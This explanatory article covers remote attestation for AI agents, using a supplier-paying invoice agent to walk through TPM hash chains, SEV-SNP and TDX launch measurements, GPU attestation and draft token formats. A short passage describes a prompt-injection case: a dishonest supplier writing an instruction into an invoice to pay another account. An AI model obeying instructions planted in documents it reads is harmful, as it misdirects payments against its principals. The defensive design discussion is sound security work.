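# Remote attestation of AI agents: tying an agent's identity to the code that was launched

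## What remote attestation is, and why a certificate is not enough for an agent

In remote attestation, one computer gives another evidence of the software it has started and the hardware running it. Protected components in the machine record the software as it loads and sign the record, so a remote party can check it without taking the owner's word. A hospital might ask for this evidence before sending patient records to another system, and a network operator might ask for it before admitting a device. Standards groups and researchers are now working out how to use remote attestation for AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model and use tools to carry out a task.

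A service normally identifies itself with a certificate, a signed document that ties a name to a cryptographic key, or an access token, a string that other services accept as a pass. Either one shows that the other party holds the right key or string, but not what program is using it. A compromised machine can still present a valid certificate and keep the trust of its peers, as Mihalcea (2026) points out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly notes that an agent can hold a correctly issued credential while running a compromised model on a machine that somebody has tampered with.

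### An agent that pays invoices

For example, a furniture maker might hire an agent company to pay its suppliers. The company's agent reads each invoice, matches it with a purchase order, and asks the furniture maker's bank to make the payment. The agent company wrote the agent and runs it for this customer on a machine it rents from a cloud provider. The language model comes from another firm. The agent holds a key with which it signs payment requests, and the bank knows that key.

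The cloud provider and the agent company are both operators. The cloud provider controls the physical machine and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several tenants, while the agent company controls what runs on its share. An administrator at the cloud provider could copy the key out of memory and use it from his own program, or an engineer at the agent company, in a hurry, could install a version that skips the purchase-order check. In either case, the bank would receive correctly signed requests and could not tell that anything was wrong.

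### The parts

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from data, such that nobody can feasibly find other data with the same number. Changing one character of the agent's program changes its hash. When a machine hashes code or configuration while loading it, the result is called a measurement. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

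A certificate chain shows who a public key belongs to. Each certificate is signed with the key of the one above it, up to a root that the checker already trusts. In attestation, the root belongs to the platform's maker. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the examples of Intel, for its TDX virtual machines, and Amazon Web Services, for its Nitro Enclaves. The difference matters to a bank that worries about its cloud provider, because with Nitro the root belongs to that provider.

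A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an environment whose memory and execution the processor's hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, the hypervisor and their administrators. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must be sound for a security claim to hold. On an ordinary rented machine, the invoice agent's trusted computing base includes the provider's hypervisor. A TEE removes the hypervisor from that base, but the processor, its firmware and whatever software the agent company put inside the TEE remain part of it.

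### One exchange, step by step

The common vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the IETF published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It is an informational document, not an internet standard, and it defines the roles and the messages between them but leaves the formats to other specifications. One such format is the Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711, 2025), which *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists as a Proposed Standard.

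In these terms, the agent's machine is the attester and the bank is the relying party, which acts on the outcome. A verifier, such as a checking service the bank has chosen, sits between them. An exchange might go as follows.

1. The agent asks to make a payment. The bank replies with a nonce, an unpredictable number for this occasion only, which it has obtained from the verifier.
2. A protected component of the agent's machine collects the measurements and the facts about the platform, adds the nonce and signs the whole. The signed statement is the evidence.
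3. The bank forwards the evidence to the verifier without interpreting it.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with its reference values, the measurements it expects. It sends the bank a signed attestation result.
5. The bank applies its own policy to that result and decides whether to pay.

The verifier's judgement and the bank's decision are separate on purpose. Birkholz and colleagues write that trust "is a choice one makes about another system", while trustworthiness is a quality of that system that can inform the choice. The bank may accept the verifier's result and still refuse a payment of a million euros.

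Step 4 works only if the people relying on the reference values know what they represent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this problem for agents with secret code. The agent company can prove that a program with a certain hash is running, but the hash alone will not convince the bank that the program checks purchase orders. One solution is for an auditor to inspect the code and publish a finding tied to its hash. The bank can then confirm that the audited program is running without seeing the code.

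The nonce prevents replay. Without it, somebody could record good evidence in March, change the agent, and present the March evidence in June. Since the signature covers the nonce, the verifier can tell that the machine signed after the nonce existed. A timestamp would also work if the machine had a trustworthy clock, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have access only to a clock outside the protected area. They also describe epoch identifiers, which are values that a distributor broadcasts to everyone at intervals. With these, the verifier doesn't have to remember a nonce for every machine, but an attacker who can delay the broadcasts may get old evidence accepted as fresh.

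A nonce dates the signature, though, and the measurement beneath it may be much older. For that case RFC 9334 gives a test which, in plainer symbols, is

(t_check − t_nonce) + (t_sign − t_measure) < limit

The verifier can use its own clock to measure the time since it issued the nonce, but it has to rely on the machine for the time between measuring and signing. Suppose the cloud machine measured the invoice agent when it started on Monday morning, and the bank asks for evidence on Thursday morning. The bank gets the evidence two seconds after issuing the nonce, but the machine took the measurement three days before signing it. With a limit of one minute, the evidence fails because the measurement is too old. A bank dealing with a long-running agent will probably require a recent signature, allow an older measurement, and accept that it is learning what somebody launched on Monday.

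*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) rightly claims only that a successful check gives the relying party evidence that the remote system started with the approved software in a genuine TEE. The strength of that evidence depends on the TEE's design, whether the list of approved software is up to date, and the hardware vendor's attestation service.

### Passport or background check

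Birkholz and colleagues call the exchange above the background-check model, after employers who ask other institutions to confirm a candidate's claims. In their passport model, the machine sends its evidence directly to the verifier and keeps the signed result it gets back. It can then show that result to any relying party that trusts the verifier, as a traveller shows the same passport at each border.

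Mihalcea considers the background check essential where freshness matters most. The passport is better for speed and scale, and for cases where the relying party cannot reach the verifier. But if the verifier issues a passport at nine and somebody alters the machine at ten, the passport still looks valid at eleven, so it needs an expiry time that relying parties enforce. With a background check, the relying party has to wait for the verifier before every decision. If an outside firm runs the verifier, that firm also learns which agents deal with which bank, and when.

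The same machine can use both arrangements with different relying parties, which seems the sensible choice for the invoice agent. The service that stores purchase orders could accept a passport valid for an hour. The bank has better reason to ask for new evidence before a large payment. Mihalcea lists payment initiation among the high-impact actions that call for fresh evidence at the moment of acting, even over an already open connection.

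A bank may run software that cannot process attestation results and that the bank cannot easily change. *Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, Richardson and Birkholz, 2026) addresses such relying parties, with an "ancient COBOL program" as its extreme case. It proposes that a credential authority, the party that issues credentials, act as the relying party for attestation. The authority checks the attestation result and only then gives the agent an ordinary certificate or token, so the bank's software needs no change. The certificate is then enough for the bank, but only because the authority has already checked the attestation result, and only while the key stays where it was during that check.

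### From security chips to confidential machines

Remote attestation is much older than AI agents. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, designed the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip whose first deployed version dates from 2003. Firmware and boot software send hashes to the chip, which stores them and signs them on request. A TPM can therefore help show that a machine booted the expected system. But it does not protect a running program, so whoever controls the operating system can still read the agent's memory and copy its key.

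Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which reached PC processors in 2015, added the shielding. A developer could place parts of a program in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system cannot access. This keeps the trusted computing base small, but someone has to decide which parts go inside. Confidential virtual machines shield a whole virtual machine instead. AMD introduced SEV-SNP in 2021, and Intel followed with TDX in 2023. An existing agent can run in a confidential virtual machine with few changes, but the trusted computing base then includes a guest operating system.

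Graphics processors (GPUs) were the last to gain this protection. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, extends the protected area to GPU memory, which holds a language model's weights and working data while it runs. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of this hardware for agents, cites a 2025 poll of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC. In the poll, 18% reported using confidential computing, the general name for work inside TEEs, in production, and another 57% were piloting or testing it. The 18% figure is the better guide to how often a bank can expect to encounter the technology.

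Researchers have questioned whether a record of loaded code is the right thing to attest. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes how research moved from attesting the state of the platform toward attesting properties of the running program. It also presents a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it is authorized to do.

### What is different about an agent

Nearly everything so far also applies to a payroll service, which holds keys and runs on rented machines too. But much more of an agent's behaviour comes from outside its program file. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that analyses employee records for financial compliance. The enterprise wrote the agent's control logic and a small add-on that adjusts the model, but the model belongs to a third party. The agent also depends on a second agent,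 which consults a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. These all shape the output, and no single party controls them. Mihalcea adds that an agent's model, prompts and permitted tools can change while the program stays the same, and usually change more often than the platform does. If the bank checks only the hash of the invoice agent's program, it could miss a new prompt that tells the agent to waive purchase orders below 5,000 euros.

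An agent's memory can also change its behavior. Because it carries context from one task to the next, two copies that started from identical code may treat the same invoice differently a few days later. The text an agent reads can also steer it. As Forough and colleagues put it, the logic of an ordinary service is fixed in advance and separate from the data, whereas an agent's model chooses the next action based on its current input. A dishonest supplier could therefore write an instruction into an invoice to pay a different account. The attestation would still pass, because nobody would have stolen a key or altered the program.

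Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are access keys that several programs use at once. Such a key does not show which agent is calling. Credentials for individual workloads (running instances of software with a specific purpose) are a clear improvement, but Otsuka and colleagues warn that this kind of identity "authenticates the container and not the content". Neither these credentials nor attestation can guarantee what the program will do next, but attestation can tie the agent's identity to the code and settings that were launched, which establishes much more than possession of a key.

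Whether agent identities should work this way is still under discussion. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, asks the public whether to tie agent identities to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce it. NIST has since released a summary of the replies and was still inviting comments in November 2026.

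### Three questions for the bank

Before the bank lets the invoice agent move money, it needs to know that the platform's processor is genuine, its firmware has the current security fixes, and its protective features are switched on. The bank also needs to consider physical attacks, since a chip that was sound when it left the factory may now be in a building where people can open the machine's case.

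The bank also needs to know whether the right agent was started. It must be the furniture maker's own instance of the version that checks purchase orders, with the intended prompts and settings. Anyone who obtains the same software can start an identical copy on equally good hardware, and its measurements will match.

The last question is whether the operator can interfere. The cloud provider can if its staff can read or change the agent's memory. The agent company's case is more awkward, because the company chose the code and may have good reasons to log in and repair it. If its engineers can do that after launch, they can also replace the prompt or take the key, and the bank must again rely on the company's word.

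## Measuring an agent at launch

To recognise the right agent, the bank needs a value to compare with the one it expects. A hash would be enough for a single file, but to launch the invoice agent the machine loads firmware, then a kernel (the central part of the operating system), then the agent's program, then its prompt and settings. By the time the last piece is in memory, the earlier ones are already running, and someone who had tampered with one could make it report a false hash for itself.

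### Chaining the hashes

A TPM deals with this by keeping registers that software can extend but never overwrite. Software passes in the hash of a component, and the chip computes

new register = H(old register, H(component))

where H is a hash function that takes its inputs joined end to end. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, describe how a machine uses these registers, of which a TPM has 24, while it boots. Every stage measures the next one before passing control to it. A tampered kernel therefore starts running only after the boot software has recorded its hash. The kernel can add more entries, but it cannot remove its own.

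Here is a toy version, which is completely insecure but easy to work by hand:

new = (31 × old + m) mod 997

Here, m is the hash of a component, and "mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. The register starts at 0. Suppose the kernel, program and prompt have hash values of 120, 45 and 78.

1. Kernel: 31 × 0 + 120 = 120.
2. Program: 31 × 120 + 45 = 3,765, which leaves 774.
3. Prompt: 31 × 774 + 78 = 24,072, which leaves 144.

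If somebody changes the program from 45 to 46, the register ends at 175. If the first two components swap places, it ends at 184. A bank that expects 144 would notice either change. Order is worth recording because a payment policy that loads after the agent starts work doesn't apply to its first payments.

The toy example is insecure because an attacker can solve for the number he needs. If he has loaded program 46, the register holds 775, and a prompt with the value 47 brings it back to 144. AMD and Intel use a hash function called SHA-384, which has 2^384 possible outputs, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a component that would set the register to a chosen value.

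The bank can tell from a final value of 175 that something is wrong, but not where. The machine therefore also keeps an event log, a list of everything it measured. The verifier replays the log through the formula and checks that the result equals the signed register. Anyone can store the log, since a false entry would make the replay fail.

The replay cannot reveal a component that nobody measured, though. To look for such gaps, Lacko and Švenda recorded every command passing between a virtual machine and its software TPM. They studied Linux systems that use systemd, the program that starts and manages services on many distributions, in versions from 2020 to 2025. They found no common pattern of measurement, and some behaviour had changed without documentation. Some services produced measurements too inconsistent for reliable attestation on those systems. A verifier that reuses its expected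 values after a routine system update may well reject an uncompromised machine.

### Registers in a confidential virtual machine

AMD calls the chained value in SEV-SNP the launch digest. A separate security processor on the chip computes it while the hypervisor assembles the virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the calculation. For each page of initial memory, the security processor hashes together the current digest, the hash of the page's contents, the page's address, its type and its access permissions. Loading the same code at another address therefore gives a different digest. The digest also includes the starting state of the virtual processors, so the digest of a machine with eight virtual processors will not match one calculated for four.

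The digest normally includes only the firmware and the processors' initial state, according to *SNPGuard* (2024), which presents open-source tools for attesting these machines. The tools use modified firmware to extend what the digest covers. Before launch, the hypervisor hashes the kernel, its initial file system and its boot options, and writes the hashes into the firmware image, which the security processor then measures. When the firmware runs, it hashes the three items again and stops the boot if any hash doesn't match the one in the image.

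The cloud provider controls the hypervisor that supplies these hashes, but if it inserts false ones, the digest changes and the bank notices. If it inserts the right hashes and then supplies a different kernel, the boot stops. Asad and colleagues point out that the digest still leaves out disks that the machine mounts later and code that it downloads. Most agents are loaded in one of these two ways, so the digest does not cover them.

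Intel's TDX has one launch register and four more that software can extend at run time. The launch register holds a measurement of the virtual firmware and stays fixed for the life of the machine (Yang, Wang and colleagues, *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, 2026). The run-time registers start at zero, and each extension applies the chaining formula above with SHA-384 (*Intel TDX Demystified*, 2023).

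Yang and colleagues use a Merkle tree to make one of these registers cover the whole system disk. Software hashes each block of the disk, then hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats until a single root hash remains. They put the root in the same file as the kernel and boot options, and the machine measures that file as it boots. Linux then checks each disk block against the tree when it reads the block, so the machine doesn't have to read the whole disk at boot.

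SEV-SNP has no counterpart to Intel's run-time registers, so recording later loads requires a virtual TPM, which is software that behaves like a TPM chip. If the virtual TPM runs outside the confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor relays every command to it. Lacko and Švenda could record the commands from that position, and a cloud provider could alter them. Asad and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which the virtual TPM runs inside the confidential virtual machine, in a small module with more privileges than the guest operating system. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) proposes using a virtual TPM to measure everything from the firmware up to the program that produces the evidence.

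### What counts as the agent

Since software can add nearly anything to a run-time register, the agent company has to choose what belongs there. *AgenTEE* (2026), a system for running agents on users' own devices, defines the agent's code to include prompt templates, decision logic, rules for coordinating steps, and memory management. It also protects the model's weights and the cache of text the model has already processed. Someone who can alter that cache can steer the agent without changing the visible prompt. But the cache doesn't exist at launch, so a launch measurement can't include it.

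Existing systems sometimes measure less than users might assume. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs a container image (a program packaged with the libraries it needs) inside a confidential virtual machine. According to Yang and colleagues, it measures the guest operating system but not the image, because images can be so large that measuring them would be too slow. A bank could therefore confirm that an approved Linux system was running without learning anything about the invoice agent inside it.

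*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) has the opposite gap. Its simulated system compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions before the agent runs, and refuses any mismatch. It does not measure the program, the container or the host, and the checks run in the same process as everything else, as the paper acknowledges. In a real deployment, an engineer who could change the agent's program could also remove the checks. The bank can rely on a prompt's hash only if measured software computed it and the chain of measurements extends unbroken to the hardware.

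Agents written in Python need extra care because the Linux feature that hashes files as the system loads them works best for compiled programs. It can miss scripts that a running program fetches or generates. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) describe this limit in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public review draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies. Protecting a disk with a Merkle tree covers the scripts stored on it, but not those that arrive over the network. Spina and colleagues also advise keeping system prompts and filter rules in their own files so that the machine can measure each one separately.

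The choices for the invoice agent might look like this. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular job.

| Component | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Measure; require an exact match | It runs first and starts the chain |
| Kernel and boot options | Measure; require an exact match | A boot option can switch off a protection |
| Container image | Measure; accept a short list of versions | It contains the libraries, which need regular security fixes |
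| Agent code that signs payments | Measure; require an exact match | It holds the key |
| Other agent code | Measure; accept a list of versions | It changes often and should have no access to the key |
| System prompt | Record its hash; accept a list of versions | It shapes the agent's judgement, and the company will keep editing it |
| Tool list | Measure; require an exact match | A new tool could provide another way to move money or data |
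| Policy file | Measure; require an exact match | It contains the purchase-order rule and the payment limits |
| Model weights | Record a digest if the company runs the model itself | A different model may read the same invoice differently |
| Adapters | Record a digest separately from the base model's | They are small, but can change the model's behaviour considerably |

Purchase orders are missing from the table because they change every day. The company can instead measure the purchase-order database's address and identifying key, so that nobody can point the agent at another database without being detected. Spina and colleagues similarly propose including a signed list of approved data sources in the expected configuration of agents that look up documents.

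### Measuring everything or only a core

Suppose the agent company measures every component into one register, and has three kernels, four versions of the program and five prompts in use. The register can then end at any of 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 values, and the bank needs a list of them all. With the event log, the verifier can instead check each entry separately against 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 approved hashes. But someone still has to approve every new prompt before the agent can use it. If the company edits its prompts twice a week, the bank will either delay the updates or start approving them without proper review.

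Alternatively, the company could split the agent in two. A small core would hold the signing key and apply the payment policy, while the part that works with the language model would only propose payments. The bank would accept only specific measurements for the core, the policy and the system beneath them. The company could then change the prompt freely and more easily keep the agent's name stable across updates.

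The core has to obtain its facts independently. If it accepts a purchase order from the part that runs the model, a misled model can pass it a fake one. The core should fetch the order itself and compare the supplier, amount and account number. If a prompt then told the agent to waive purchase orders below 5,000 euros, the core would still refuse to sign without one.

This protects the bank only from mistakes that the policy covers. If the policy doesn't require a delivery note, a changed prompt could lead the agent to pay for goods that never arrived, and the core would sign as long as the order matched. An agent that gives legal advice or screens job applicants needs a fuller measurement, because its work depends mostly on the model's judgement, and a small core could enforce very little of that.

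Yang and colleagues built a layered design for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. When a machine starts, it measures the design's supervising program into a run-time register. The supervisor stops extending that register once setup is complete. It then hashes each workload's specification, including its images, environment variables and commands, and places a value derived from that hash in a field that the processor signs along with the evidence. They chose not to add each workload to the register because workloads start and stop, and a verifier would need the machine's whole history to interpret the register's value. The drawback is that changing the supervisor requires a restart. Omega, an agent platform by Bodea and colleagues, also uses layered measurement.

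A similar division seems right for the invoice agent. The bank should require exact values for the core and the policy, and receive the hashes of the prompt and the model as additional entries. It can ignore those entries when deciding on an ordinary payment and consult them if a payment goes wrong. They cover only the versions present at launch, unless the core also reports later changes.

### When the model runs elsewhere

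Many agents call a model over a network, so the model's weights are not on the measured machine. The agent's measurement can include the provider's address, the name of the requested model and the key the agent expects the provider to use. These identify the service but not the weights, so the provider could replace the model behind the same name without changing the agent's measurement.

The bank can trust the provider's word, perhaps backed by a contract, or the provider can attest its own machines. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* cites Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure, which runs a language model inside a confidential virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt. The invoice agent's core could check the provider's evidence before sending an invoice. The bank would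 then learn from the agent's measurement that the core performs this check, so it wouldn't need to contact the provider.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further and attests individual answers. Its evidence links an output to the inputs, the system prompt and a digest of the weights. An auditor investigating a disputed payment could use this evidence to establish which model had read the invoice, but not whether the model had read it correctly.

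If the provider offers no attestation, the case for a small core is stronger. The bank then has to assume that the model may propose any payment, and ask whether the core would stop the bad ones.

### Tying in large weights

When the company does run the model itself, the wethe model's weights can be slow to measure because of their size. Spina and colleagues note that weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes and consider the delay from hashing them at boot unacceptable. At an assumed speed of two gigabytes a second, hashing 100 gigabytes would take 50 seconds. That delay matters little for an invoice agent that starts on Monday and runs all week, but it is probably too long for a service that starts new copies whenever demand rises.

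Spina and colleagues prefer authenticated encryption, which adds a short tag to the encrypted file. Software computes the tag with the secret key, and decryption fails if anyone without the key has altered the file. The procedure has three steps:

1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. A key service checks the machine's evidence and releases the key only if the evidence passes.
3. The machine decrypts the weights, checks the tag and records the resulting digest as evidence.

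The machine has to decrypt confidential weights anyway, so the check requires no separate pass through the file. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes such a key service, which itself runs in a TEE and waits for acceptable evidence from both the virtual machine and its GPUs.

Spina and colleagues write that this gives assurance equivalent to hashing. That is true against an outsider, but not against someone who has the key. If the agent company holds the key, an engineer there can use it to encrypt a different model, and decryption will still succeed. Recording the tag may not help, because with common methods such as AES-GCM, someone who knows the key can construct another file with the same tag. The bank should therefore want either the model's maker to control the key or the evidence to include a true hash of the weights.

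Several techniques reduce the time spent computing true hashes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the digest in all later evidence. A Merkle tree lets many processors hash different parts of the file at once. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses the GPU for hashing and processes a model in chunks when it doesn't fit in GPU memory. It also proposes verifying a base model once and reusing the result for all variants built on it, which would suit a company with one large model and many adapters.

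*Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity on Blockchain* (2026) gives each named tensor (a block of numbers in the model) its own place in the tree. If the root doesn't match, a checker can find which tensor changed. This is more useful to the agent company's engineers than to the bank, which will refuse the payment whichever tensor changed.

### Where the expected values come from

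A matching measurement is only as trustworthy as the procedure that produced the reference value. If the agent company sends the bank a list of approved hashes, the hurried engineer who removes the purchase-order check can add the altered agent's hash to the list, and the agent will pass.

Spina and colleagues address this danger by dividing the list. The platform vendor sets the values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring software, and the customer sets those for its own applications. The verifier must be able to distinguish the vendor's values from the customer's, for example by their signing keys, so that a customer's administrator cannot approve a modified kernel. The same division would help the bank one level up, where the furniture maker could sign the policy file and the agent company only the prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*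 describes a conflict of interest when an agency keeps the list for its own system, and suggests an independent custodian instead.

Whoever keeps the list needs a way to connect each hash to readable source code. The strongest way is a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because they embed details such as dates and folder names. Yang and colleagues report that their operating system image is reproducible bit for bit. An auditor can therefore build it on her own computer and calculate the register values a genuine machine should report, without trusting the company's build server.

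If a reproducible build is impractical, the build system can sign a record of which source it used and which file it produced. The auditor then has to trust the build system and its signing key. Spina and colleagues call for signed container images, each with a signed inventory of its components. The verifier has to confirm that every listed component is present in the stated version and that the machine has loaded nothing else.

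A transparency log is a public record that anyone can read and from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. In the grant-evaluation design, the agency signs the approved hashes of the model, scoring rules, prompt template and runtime when it adopts them, and records them in such a log, so it cannot later claim to have approved something else. For the bank, the log is useful only if the verifier rejects hashes that are missing from it. Otherwise an operator could run an unlisted version and leave no trace in the log.

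Publishing the hash of a confidential file can also reveal its contents if they are easy to guess. For example, if the only unknown in a policy file is the payment limit, a dishonest supplier could hash a version for every likely limit and see which hash matches the published one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* states that hashes of private values reveal nothing about the original, which is reasonable for a long, unpredictable prompt but not for a file like this. Adding a long random value to the file before hashing prevents the attack.

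None of these methods shows that the code is good. Asad and colleagues note that the hardware measures an image with a backdoor as accurately as a sound one, and they describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". The bank still needs an auditor's finding about the code, tied to its hash.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a transparency log doesn't guarantee that anybody has inspected the entries. It does stop an operator from deploying a malicious build and hiding it afterwards. Because nobody can audit everything, the group suggests that a vendor pay for one careful audit that all its customers can rely on. A small core helps here too, because an auditor could read a few thousand lines of payment code thoroughly, but not the whole of Linux and a machine-learning library. Nobody can review model weights by reading them, so evaluators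 have to test the model and publish the results with its hash. The bank can then at least confirm that the tested model is the one in use.

### A draft format for agent claims

The bank and the agent company also have to agree on a format for recording all this. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes an extension of the existing token format, called EAT-AI. It adds fields for a model's name, the hash of its weights, a digest of its architecture, a digest of the policy on inputs, the interfaces the agent may call, and a reference to an inventory of its software. Each digest comes with a label for its hash function, so users can adopt a new function without changing the format.

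The platform's token may contain the agent's token, which may contain one for each model, and different owners can sign different tokens. For the invoice agent, the agent company could sign the agent's token and the model's maker could sign the model's. Messous and colleagues want the weights' hash to come from a trusted layer beneath the agent rather than the agent itself. They also recommend hashing the model file rather than the numbers in memory, so a verifier still relies on measured loading code to put the right numbers on the GPU. If the agent reaches a model through a cloud service, the token contains a name that the verifier can match with a statement from the provider.

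The draft would not yet meet the bank's needs. It has no field for the system prompt, and mentions prompts and tools only as possible future additions. Several of its fields, such as the identity of the training data and the privacy setting used in training, describe events long before launch. The machine cannot measure those, so the bank would have to rely on whoever signed that part of the token. The draft also only recommends tying the claims to hardware "where available", so a correctly formatted token may have no hardware evidence behind it.

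EAT-AI is an individual proposal, not an IETF standard, and no working group has adopted it. Its latest version, the second, dates from 23 February 2026 and expired on 27 August. Huang's earlier proposal, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (2025), concerned agents' capabilities and has also expired. The IETF's attestation working group is developing a more general format for measured components, which Messous and colleagues cite. Until one of these efforts produces a standard, the bank and the agent company will have to define their own fields for the prompt, tools and policy.

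## Checking that the platform is suitable

Before the verifier looks at the agent's measurements, it checks the platform that signed them.

### The processor's evidence

The verifier first checks the report's signature. An AMD processor signs its report with a key that depends on both the individual chip and its firmware version. An intermediate authority at AMD certifies that key, and AMD's root certifies the intermediate authority, as Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains. On a TDX machine, an SGX enclave signs the report, and the certificate chain ends at Intel. Without this check, the verifier would accept a report from any ordinary program that filled in the measurements the bank expects.

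A valid signature does not show that the platform is genuine if someone has extracted the key from its chip. Chip makers publish lists of certificates they have revoked, and the verifier has to check every certificate in the chain against a current list. With an old list, it would keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key. If the verifier cannot get a current list, it should refuse the payment, since an attacker who controls the network could otherwise block the download and keep using a revoked key.

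Next come the firmware and microcode, the low-level software of the security processor and the main processor. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a talk for AMD, describes four sets of version numbers in each report:

- Current: what is running now.
- Committed: the oldest version to which the provider can return.
- Reported: the version the provider chooses to show, which can be lower than the committed one but never higher.
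- Launch: what was running when this virtual machine started.

The bank should apply its minimum to the committed version. Suppose version 24 fixes a serious flaw, and the provider has installed it without committing it. The machine is safe for now, but the provider could still go back to version 23. The launch version matters too, because a key the agent created under version 23 may already have leaked. Each component also needs its own minimum, since new microcode doesn't make up for an old boot loader.

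Intel's verification service gives a machine's firmware a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate" and lists the security advisories that apply. *Verifying Your Deployment*, from the language model company Cohere, treats "OutOfDate" as a warning that may be acceptable depending on the advisories. Spina and colleagues allow only a pass or a fail for the platform. The stricter rule seems better for payments, partly because the advisory list has been wrong before. Intel acknowledged that its verification library could omit advisories for an out-of-date machine, for example listing five when seven applied. A bank that accepted old firmware unless it saw a particular advisory could have accepted a vulnerable machine.

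The verifier must also confirm that debugging is off. An owner can allow the host to debug a virtual machine, which helps during development but lets the host read the machine's memory. The launch measurement is the same either way, so a verifier that compared only measurements would miss this. Another setting controls whether a migration agent may move the virtual machine to another host. If it may, the verifier has to check the migration agent as well, so the bank would do better to forbid such moves.

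Other settings, such as simultaneous multithreading, involve a trade-off. Simultaneous multithreading lets two threads share a processor core, and one thread can sometimes infer the other's data from how long shared operations take. Cohere expects it to be off on AMD machines, while Edgeless Systems allows it in Contrast, its product for running containers in confidential virtual machines. Turning it off reduces processing capacity somewhat, but an invoice agent probably doesn't need all of it.

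AMD's report also shows whether the machine has checked for memory aliases, meaning two addresses that lead to the same physical memory. Without that check, an attacker might alter protected memory through the second address. Another field shows whether the processor stops the host from reading the encrypted contents of memory. Otherwise, the host could learn something about the underlying data by watching the encrypted contents change.

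Finally, the verifier compares the launch measurement with its approved values for the virtual machine's own firmware. Without this check, the cloud provider could supply firmware that falsifies the record of everything loaded afterwards. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the AMD launch measurement covers a layer called the paravisor, which runs the virtual TPM. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some low-level components from hardware vendors and cloud platforms are closed source. The verifier can confirm that these are the known versions, but the bank's own auditor cannot read their source code.

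### Adding the GPU

If the agent company runs the language model itself, the invoices will probably pass through a GPU, which the processor's report doesn't cover. An NVIDIA GPU signs its own report with a key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The verifier checks that signature, the certificates, and the firmware and driver versions, and confirms that debugging is off. It must also require confidential mode, because the GPU can run the model without it, and the host can then read the invoices.

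Data also has to travel safely between the two chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts data into a shared buffer and the GPU collects it from there. It says that access controls protect the GPU's own memory, which is not encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes GPU memory as encrypted, but Yin and Wang's account better explains why computation on the GPU loses almost no speed.

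Checking the two reports separately does not show that the reported GPU is the one attached to the virtual machine. A dishonest provider could run the invoice agent in a genuine confidential virtual machine, attach an unprotected GPU, and submit a report from a protected GPU in another machine. Both reports would pass, but the provider could read every invoice.

Spina and colleagues therefore want to calculate the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's, so that the verifier can work it out independently. This prevents pairing a new processor report with an old GPU report. But the provider could still forward the new nonce to a different GPU. To prevent that, software inside the virtual machine should request the GPU's report over its own encrypted session with the GPU, and refuse to send data to the GPU if the report fails verification. The verifier can rely on this only if the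 measurements cover that software.

A machine with eight GPUs needs eight reports, and Spina and colleagues reject the whole machine if any report fails. On NVIDIA's B300 servers, several customers' GPUs can share switches that the host manages. Yin and Wang found that a customer could check each GPU and the visible state of the connections, but not the switches' routing tables or the program that configures the switches. NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between GPUs, which limits what a wrong route would reveal, but a bank that distrusts the cloud provider still has a reason to prefer a single GPU if the model fits on one.

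### Which hardware suits an agent

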